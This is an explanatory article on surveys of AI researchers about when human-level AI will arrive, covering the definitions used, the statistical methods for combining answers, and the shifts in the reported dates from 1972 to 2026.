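# Expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, and the difference between Asian and Western researchers

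## What do these surveys ask, and whom do they ask?

A timeline survey asks people to estimate when machines will match or surpass humans at all or nearly all human work. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled people at a lecture series at University College London in 1972, and most of them thought this was at least fifty years off, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 such surveys when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveys researchers who publish at the field's leading venues. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer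 new questions every month.

Most of the large surveys from 2016 to 2022 put a 50% chance of human-level AI at around 2060, and later rounds put it earlier. In the 2016 round, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected it decades sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Both results depend on the exact question asked, which has varied a good deal.

There is no generally accepted model for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that forecasters must therefore combine noisy methods: extrapolating trends, comparing AI with earlier technologies, applying economic models, consulting markets and professional forecasters, and asking the people who build the systems. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an estimate of how much AI already speeds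 up AI research at Anthropic to conclude that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without any AI. This milestone is narrower than human-level performance at all work, and other forecasters do not agree on the model behind the forecast.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) points out that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been strikingly regular, and people close to the work might notice a similar regularity in AI. It also cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review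 of forecasting methods, adds that nobody can have a track record on an event of this type, so nobody can check how well calibrated the experts are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace answers such doubts by arguing that governments rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide to hurry or regulate it, and that the explicit guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding. This is a good reason to ask researchers but a weak reason to trust their answers to the nearest decade, and Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

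### What counts as human-level AI

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom popularised one of the standard terms, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. Their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) defined it as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and her co-authors gave the term a stricter definition in ESPAI, where HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Specialists do confuse the two definitions. For example, the 2026 review just mentioned quotes the older, easier one while discussing answers to the newer one.

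Some ESPAI respondents date a second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), instead of HLMI. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. In both questions, respondents are told to disregard any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a juror.

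Other surveys used different definitions. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided every term for general intelligence and asked when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people currently do for pay. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues kept the abbreviation HLMI but used it to mean "human-level machine intelligence", with a lower threshold. They gave the older ESPAI wording only to people they recontacted from the 2016 survey. The newest definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a LEAP round held in April and May 2026. The organisers used numbers to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

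| Survey | Milestone | How much work | Standard to reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI | Most professions | A typical human | No condition |
| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI, from 2016 | HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI, from 2016 | FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
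| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of human tasks | 99% of tasks people now do for pay | A typical human | No condition |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid for the task | No condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, 2026 | AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labor |

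ESPAI's HLMI is the hardest of the task-based milestones to reach, mainly because of the word "every". If machines could do everything except wire a new house, or could do that too but only at twice an electrician's price, HLMI would not have arrived, though the threshold used by Zhang and colleagues might have been met years earlier. Anyone answering consistently should therefore date HLMI no earlier than that 2019 milestone. The last few percent of tasks can add decades to a forecast. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median wait for a 50% chance that machines could do half of all paid tasks was 10 years. It was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

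In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents predicted that FAOL would come more than sixty years after HLMI. Yet if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should be about as hard as HLMI and come no later.

LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, but harder in two. It excludes physical work, allows a tenth of the tasks in each occupation to go undone, and allows a system to be five times as expensive as a person. But the system must beat a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, which is a much higher standard than a typical human, and it must be on sale, so a laboratory prototype would not count.

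The surveys also differ on whether one machine must do all the tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked separately about narrow systems that together cover the tasks and about a "broadly capable" system, meaning a single algorithm that can handle a wide variety of them. Zhang and colleagues let machines meet the threshold collectively. The LEAP definition refers to one commercial system. A respondent who expects thousands of specialised programs to take over the economy could give an early date in 2019 and a late one in 2026 without changing their mind.

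### What an even-odds date means

Respondents usually pair dates with probabilities instead of naming a single year. In ESPAI, half of them answer fixed-probabilities questions, in which they estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half answer fixed-years questions, in which they give a probability for each of several set dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. Either way, one person's answer is three points on a curve that rises over time. The year at which the curve passes 50% is that person's even-odds date.

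Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. The even-odds date is 2050, which means the researcher thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as not. The researcher also sees a 10% chance that it still won't exist in 2100. A newspaper might misreport this answer by saying that the researcher "expects human-level AI in 2050".

The researcher's most likely years for HLMI come before 2050, the even-odds date. The researcher has put 40 percentage points on the fifteen years from 2035 to 2050, or about 2.7 points a year, and another 40 on the following fifty years, or only 0.8 points a year. Those later years pull the average past 2050, to about 2062 if we start from 2026, take the middle of each period, and use 2120 for the last tenth. If the researcher thinks there is any chance that HLMI will never come, the average has no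 finite value. The average can also be later than the median across a group. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and the median of their even-odds dates (the middle one, when sorted) was 2040, while the mean was 2081 because a minority gave very late answers.

Surveys need a way to record the answer "never". Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a box to tick. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the answer open and treated anything beyond 5,000 years as "never", an answer that 15 of their 164 full respondents gave for the 99% milestone. The LEAP organisers first asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. The 2050 date is conditional, so it is not an even-odds date in the ESPAI sense.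 Someone holding exactly the median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, the experts' 75% point (three quarters of 80%), so their unconditional even-odds date would fall between those years.

### Feasibility, adoption and disruption

Both ESPAI milestones concern what machines could do. The questionnaire includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and for the survey's narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. Truck driving would count as automated once machines could do it better and more cheaply than drivers, even if the law, insurers or customers kept every driver in work for another twenty years. FAOL could therefore arrive with everybody still employed, although it sounds like a forecast of mass unemployment. Grace and colleagues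 suspect that some respondents considered adoption anyway. LEAP's definition is closer to adoption because it requires a product at a tolerable price, though nobody has to buy it.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the study, about both AI's capabilities and its economic effects. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with only 5% of American workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was similar in both groups. This suggests that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect employment.

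When estimating HLMI dates, ESPAI respondents must also "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a phrase Müller and Bostrom had used before. Someone who fears a world war in the 2030s should set that fear aside, and so may give an earlier date than they would bet on. The wording leaves it unclear whether a government-ordered pause in AI development would count as a disruption. Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. ESPAI's FAOL question doesn't include the disruption condition, so the two milestones differ in this as well as in their definitions.

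### Kinds of respondent

Most of the large surveys rely on conference authors. For the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 people replied. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. In 2023 the organisers widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, which was smaller. Publication is a clear and checkable test of expertise in AI research, but it does not select for interest in the long-run future. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

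People who attend meetings on AGI differ from other respondents because they have chosen to spend time on the surveys' subject. A 2009 survey at the second AGI conference had just 21 participants. Müller and Bostrom surveyed AGI attendees along with participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the field's hundred most-cited authors. AGI attendees gave over 40% of the 170 responses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited both at mainstream conferences and at a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. Respondents from the joint meeting gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty.

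A standing panel such as LEAP has an advantage over a fresh sample because a shift in its results reflects changed minds, provided that the same people stay on the panel. For one repeated question, the organisers compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with the answers they had given nine months before. Zhang and colleagues had earlier done the same with 49 people from the 2016 ESPAI. LEAP uses "expert" more broadly, however, to include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists.

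Superforecasters have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments but are not usually AI specialists. They are practised with probabilities, which most conference authors are not, but their reputation rests largely on geopolitical questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and judged that both groups had underestimated it, superforecasters more than AI experts. LEAP also includes members of the general public. In the spring of 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2037, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028.

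## How are hundreds of answers turned into one date?

The ESPAI organisers turn each person's three answers into a curve, average all the curves, and report the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. In the 2023 round, 1,714 sets of answers about HLMI produced the date 2047. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the averaged curve the "aggregate forecast".

The organisers clean the answers first. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded roughly 8% of the 17,793 sets of answers across all the survey's milestones. Most of the discarded sets were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. If somebody typed "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, the organisers changed it to 10. They recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years, whereas in the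 2022 survey they had used the longest wait that any other respondent gave.

The organisers need curves because fixed-years answers are probabilities and fixed-probabilities answers are years, so the two can't be averaged together. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the set years also shift between rounds. "In 10 years" meant 2026 to someone answering in 2016 and 2033 to someone answering in 2023. A full curve gives a probability for every year, which makes all of these answers comparable.

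### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

The organisers use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve: a shape, k, and a scale, θ. The probability that the wait lasts about t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

and adding this up from zero to t gives F(t), the chance that the milestone has arrived within t years. When k is 1, the curve is an exponential, which means that the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same for as long as the milestone has not arrived. When k is above 1, that yearly chance starts at zero and climbs towards a fixed level.

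If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for waits of t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, a computer searches for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

This is the method of least squares. The sum is rarely zero, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. The researcher from the previous section gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, which are waits of 9, 24 and 74 years from 2026. The best-fitting gamma curve gives about 13%, 47% and 94% for the same dates, and it reaches 50% nearly two years later than the researcher's estimate. Respondents never see the curve, so they can't object to it.

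Adamczewski notes that the organisers never gave a reason for choosing the gamma distribution and knows of no strong argument for it. The gamma is convenient because it gives no probability to dates before the survey, allows a long tail of late dates, and is defined by only two numbers. Other families, such as the Weibull, share these features.

The gamma is less suitable for a milestone that may never be reached. Every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, and Zhang and colleagues, who used gamma curves for their 2019 survey, acknowledge that this is wrong for respondents who think HLMI might never exist. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. This person may think HLMI will certainly arrive eventually, or that it will be achieved within a lifetime or not at all. The answers to the fixed-years questions are the same in both cases, but a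 gamma curve can only represent the first. A curve that levelled off below 100% would need a third adjustable number to set its ceiling. Forcing the curve to reach 100% has little effect on forecasts for the next few decades, but it makes the far end of any fitted curve unreliable.

### Averaging the curves

With n respondents, whose fitted curves are F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₙ, the averaged curve is

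A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the t at which A(t) = 0.5. The organisers therefore average probabilities year by year, and do not average the respondents' dates. Statisticians call A(t) a mixture. It is the probability you would hold if you picked one respondent at random and believed that person completely.

Suppose there are just three respondents, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each with an exponential curve. Ada's even-odds date is 10 years away, Ben's is 20 and Cleo's is 200. An exponential curve with a median of m years has the formula F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), which gives these probabilities:

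| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 25.5 | 83% | 59% | 8% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 97% | 29% | 75% |
| 347 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 25.5 years. The three individual 50% dates have a median of 20 years and a mean of about 77 years. All three figures are fair summaries of the same answers, and a journalist could call any of them "the average forecast".

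The averaged curve gives a later date than Ben's because Cleo adds almost nothing to the average in the first few decades, so Ada's and Ben's probabilities have to average about 71% before the group reaches 50%. But a later answer from Cleo would delay the group's date only slightly. If Cleo's median were 2,000 years, the date would move from 25.5 to about 28.6 years, and if Cleo answered "never" it would be 29.0. The mean of the three medians, by contrast, would rise from 77 to 677 years in the first case and to infinity in the second. This is why Grace and colleagues could report that their analysis was insensitive to the figure of 100,000,000 years that they used for "never".

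Later points on the averaged curve lack this protection. The group reaches 90% only after 347 years, because Ada and Ben together can contribute at most 67 percentage points and the rest must come from Cleo. If Cleo answered "never", the group would never reach 90%. A few confident people can similarly pull up the early part of the curve. If one respondent in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive within three years, and everyone else thought this impossible, the averaged curve would show a 10% chance of it, although nobody gave that answer.

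Averaging the dates themselves would be much worse. Among 2023 respondents who gave years for set probabilities, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Three "never" answers among some 380 people would be enough to produce that mean. Very late answers also raised the mean in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, though by less.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then drew a single curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. They had planned to average probabilities, as ESPAI does, but switched because earlier research had found that the median method produced more accurate forecasts and was less sensitive to outliers. However, the median shape and the median scale may come from two people with quite different views.

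Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to the 2016 ESPAI answers. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only three years earlier, from 2061 to 2058, while the date for a 10% chance moved seven years later, from 2025 to 2032. They suggest that their curve is steep partly because a gamma curve has to approach 100% eventually. But ESPAI averages gamma curves too, so this can't explain why their curve is steeper than ESPAI's. Most of that difference must come from how the curves are combined.

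### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with new code and tested the main analytical choices one at a time. AI Impacts published the results and planned to use the code for later rounds. Adamczewski's preferred analysis differs from the original in which curve it fits to each person's answers, how it combines the curves, how it treats HLMI and FAOL, and how it displays disagreement.

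The gamma curves fit some people's answers very badly. For one respondent, who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. Adamczewski attributes the bad fits to the least-squares rule, which gives a five-point miss the same penalty near 99% as near 50%. When a gamma curve can't match all three of a person's answers, the fitted curve tends to match two almost exactly and miss the answer for 10% or 90%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

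Adamczewski tried a different rule for measuring misses, and then replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Their mathematical details are proprietary, but the fitted curves are public. Neither change affected the group's forecast much. Adamczewski found this somewhat surprising, and suggests that it is because most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging also limits the effect of a bad fit. A miss from 90% to 99.98% is huge in odds but only ten percentage points in probability, and one person's ten points barely change an average over 1,714 people. In the examples Adamczewski examined, the badly fitted point was also never the 50% answer.

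Combining the curves by their median instead of their mean has a larger effect. For each year, Adamczewski sorts the respondents' probabilities and takes the middle one. In the example above, this is always Ben's, so the group would reach 50% after 20 years and 90% after 66, instead of 25.5 and 347. In the real data, the median curve also ends up above the mean curve, but it starts below it. The early gap comes from the raw answers. Among people asked about set years, the mean probability of HLMI within 10 years was 18%, but the median was 10%. For FAOL within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median was again 10%.

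Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely for convenience, since taking the middle probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year for each probability. Some forecasting researchers instead recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This improves the forecast if the first person has good reason to be so confident, but makes it worse otherwise. ESPAI can't use the method directly because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the whole group's forecast to 0% or 100%.

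The mean and the median also serve different purposes. The mean can be used as a forecast that treats each respondent as equally likely to be right. The median is the opinion in the middle of the group, however far away the other answers are. A reader who wants to know what researchers think has good reason to prefer the median, but anyone planning for an early arrival should not ignore the minority who expect one.

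### Combining tasks and occupations

The original analysis reports the HLMI and FAOL answers separately. Adamczewski's most consequential change is to pool them, treating the two questions as different wordings of one question. There were 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and only 774 about FAOL, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
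|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2023 paper itself gives 2116 for a 50% chance of FAOL; the 2110 comes from Adamczewski's table.)

Compared with the published HLMI forecast, the new analysis moves the 20% date 17 years later, the 50% date 26 years later and the 80% date 7 years earlier. Nearly all of the 26-year shift comes from pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. When Adamczewski used the median and the flexible curves on each question separately, the 50% dates stayed very close to the published ones. Using the median matters more at the ends of the forecast. It helps bring the 80% date forward to 2103, even though FAOL, whose own 80% date was 2843, now has half the weight. The type of curve makes very little difference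 throughout.

One argument for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is that if the organisers publish two dates nearly 70 years apart, people will quote only one, and so far they have mostly quoted the earlier. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. Adamczewski also points out that ESPAI already pools fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ systematically too.

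However, 2073 depends heavily on weighting the questions equally. The data give no reason to prefer equal weights to two-to-one weights, and a different choice could put the date almost anywhere between the HLMI and FAOL results. A respondent who read the two definitions side by side might also settle on one of the original dates rather than a compromise. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. The pooled date is a useful warning against quoting 2047 alone, but it is not a better measurement of a settled opinion.

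### Doubt, disagreement and sampling error

A forecast from a survey is uncertain in at least three ways, and the published charts can easily lead readers to confuse them.

Each respondent is unsure, and the width of their probability curve measures how unsure. Ben, for example, gives a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, a 25% chance that it will arrive within about 8, and a 25% chance that it will take more than 40.

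Respondents also disagree with one another, which Adamczewski shows by shading the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, where the pooled forecast is 20%, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half stretched from 25% to 100%. When Adamczewski tried shading the middle 95%, it covered almost the whole chart. On FAOL, one large cluster of probabilities for 2080 and 2100 lies near zero and another near 100%, so an average of around 50% would describe hardly anybody. Part of this spread comes from differences in the wording people received, so researchers would disagree less if they all answered the same question.

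Averaging the curves mixes each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people. If half of a group is certain that HLMI will arrive in exactly 10 years and the other half is certain that it will take exactly 50, their averaged curve is the same as that of a group in which everyone thinks 10 and 50 years are equally likely, even though only the first group disagrees. In their charts of milestones, Grace and colleagues draw bars from the year with a 25% chance to the year with a 75% chance. They describe the bars as the respondents' uncertainty, but the bars come from the averaged curve, so they also include disagreement. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, such a bar would run from about 9 to 97 years, far wider than Ben's own range of 8 to 40.

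Sampling error arises because only some researchers answered the survey. The organisers estimate it with a bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating the averaged curve. The 2016 analysis repeated this 10,000 times and plotted the range that contained 95% of the results for each year. With only three respondents, the range would be very wide, since a new sample might consist of Ada three times, giving a date of 10 years, or Cleo three times, giving 200. With more than a thousand respondents, the new samples differ much less from one another, so the range is much narrower.

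The resulting band is narrow, but its width depends heavily on how many people replied, so a narrow band does not mean that researchers agree. The band for HLMI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample and not to a convergence of views. The number of answers rose from 461 to 1,714, which would roughly halve the width even if opinions were as scattered as before. The bootstrap also takes the question, the fitted curves and the averaging method as given, so the band does not account for the 26-year gap between 2047 and Adamczewski's 2073.

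## What dates have the surveys given since 1972?

The date by which experts give human-level AI even odds of arriving has moved later and then earlier again. In 2009, attendees of a small conference on AGI put it at 2040. The groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave dates from 2040 to 2050. Most of the surveys from 2016 to 2022 gave dates close to 2060, and in 2023 the ESPAI date fell to 2047. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts answered a different question and gave 2050 as the median year for AGI if it comes this century.

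### Before 2016

Michie's 1972 poll had 67 respondents, all British or American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They were asked whether computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human in 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Most chose 50 or more, which meant 2022 at the earliest. Nobody gave probabilities, so the poll has no even-odds date like those in later surveys. The last option also covered every date after 2022, so the poll doesn't distinguish people who expected such machines in 2030 from those who expected them in 2500.

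Researchers were even more doubtful in 2006. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a poll taken that year at a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, about 41% of participants chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

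Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel ran the 2009 survey at the second AGI conference and published it as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked 21 participants about several concrete achievements. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. People usually quote the Turing test date as the survey's date for human-level AI. Participants gave a 10% chance that AI would pass that test by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2075.

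Müller and Bostrom's overall medians were nearly the same, at 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among AGI attendees, 2048 among participants in the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both the Greek AI association and the most-cited authors. The overall median matches the AGI attendees' answer partly because they were the largest group. The most-cited authors were the closest of the four groups to the mainstream researchers surveyed later, so 2050 is the better figure to compare with later results, although only 29 of these authors replied.

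### From 2016 to 2022

The 352 respondents in the first ESPAI round gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. The 50% date was 11 years later than the one given by Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors. ESPAI's stricter definition of HLMI might explain the gap.

A survey that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales ran in early 2017 makes this explanation less convincing. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, but the 200 AI researchers who answered still gave 2061 as the even-odds date, and 101 robotics researchers gave 2065. The AI researchers put the 10% date at 2035 and the 90% date at 2109. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news website, who gave an even-odds date of 2039, more than twenty years earlier than either group of specialists.

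In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked respondents about AI doing three different shares of all paid tasks. Counting forward from that year, the median dates for a 50% chance were 2028 for half of the tasks, 2043 for 90% and 2068 for 99%. The 99% question is the closest to the ESPAI milestone.

In 2019, the 296 researchers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues gave an even-odds date of 2060. This is almost the same as the 2016 ESPAI result, but the milestone was easier to reach than ESPAI's HLMI, so the date should have been earlier if respondents had read the definitions closely and their views had not changed since 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions, which makes much of their data hard to compare with the ESPAI rounds.

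Zhang and colleagues recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey, and their answers allow a cleaner comparison because they answered the original HLMI question both times. In 2016 their even-odds date was 2062, which was 46 years away. Three years later it was 2076, which was 57 years away. They do not seem to have been unusually sceptical in 2016, since their date was only a year later than the date for all respondents.

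Why these researchers' date moved later is unclear. The 2019 respondents as a whole expected many narrower achievements sooner than researchers had in 2016, so there was no general loss of confidence in AI. Some of the 49 may have decided that success on narrow tasks was weaker evidence of human-level AI than they had thought. The change could also be due to chance. In a group this small, a few people changing their answers by several decades can move the combined date by years, and people guessing at something so uncertain may give a different number three years later without having learned anything. The result is still useful because it follows individual researchers, while the other surveys of this period compare different samples and so can't show whether anybody changed their mind.

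The 2022 ESPAI, run that summer, had 738 respondents and used almost the same questions as the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, by 2059. The later paper on the 2023 round gives the 2022 result as 2060. Rounding alone could account for the difference, since 37 and a half years from the summer of 2022 is around the start of 2060.

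In the same article, AI Impacts described the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. This is correct for the wait, which had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the wait would have fallen to 39 years even if researchers had still expected HLMI in 2061. The expected date moved one or two years earlier, over a period when AI systems learned to write fluent prose and to predict the structures of most known proteins. AI Impacts also acknowledged that leaving out the answers about FAOL, which were much later in 2016, biased its 2022 figure.

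### Where "2050 to 2060" comes from

The common claim that experts expect human-level AI between 2050 and 2060 mainly reflects surveys from 2016 to 2022, as the table shows. A dash marks a date missing from the survey's headline results.

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | – | Most answers 2022 or later (no probabilities) | – |
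| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 AGI conference attendees | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | HLMI, easier definition | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI 2016 | 352 conference authors | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI researchers | HLMI, easier definition | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 99% of paid tasks | – | 2068 | – |
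| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 conference authors | Over 90% of relevant tasks | – | 2060 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI 2022 | 738 conference authors | HLMI | – | 2059 or 2060 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | Experts on the panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | – | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | – |

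Four of the five surveys from 2016 to 2022 gave dates between 2059 and 2061. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050. Other surveys from before 2016 gave earlier dates, as did the 2023 ESPAI.

The agreement around 2060 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two ESPAI rounds and the survey by Zhang and colleagues all recruited from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one community than to independent results. The four surveys also used three different definitions of the milestone, some much easier to meet than others. Respondents with a firm view of how AI would progress should have given different dates for these milestones. Many respondents may instead have had a rough sense of when machines would rival people, and given much the same date whichever definition they saw.

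Slow publication helped keep the 2060 date in circulation. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 but published the results in June 2022, two months before AI Impacts released the first results of the 2022 ESPAI. Both surveys appeared new that summer and gave almost the same date, but Zhang and colleagues had collected their responses before the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

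### The 2023 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI

The next ESPAI round, in October 2023, came a little over a year after the previous one. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, which shortened the wait from about 38 years to 24. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and, by the original method of analysis, a 20% chance by 2031.

Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. These releases are the obvious explanation for the shift, although the surveys can't prove it. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical, so new wording was not the cause. Respondents also moved the date for FAOL much earlier, which makes a quirk of the HLMI question a less likely explanation.

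The sample did change, as the organisers went from two venues to six and almost four times as many people responded. Few of them can have answered both rounds, so the thirteen-year shift reflects both changes of mind and differences between the people asked. The 2022 date was also less precise because it was based on only 461 answers about HLMI. Even so, the change in sample could account for the whole shift only if NeurIPS authors differed very greatly from their colleagues at similar venues.

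The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the results in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that HLMI covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. Headlines about human-level AI in 2047 tend to leave this out. A respondent could expect AI to outperform people at all office work in the 2030s and still give 2047 for HLMI, because they thought robots would probably need another decade to learn plumbing and nursing.

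Specialists still commonly quote the 2023 result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, uses 2047 in its summary of expert surveys, although the answers behind that date were two and a half years old by then.

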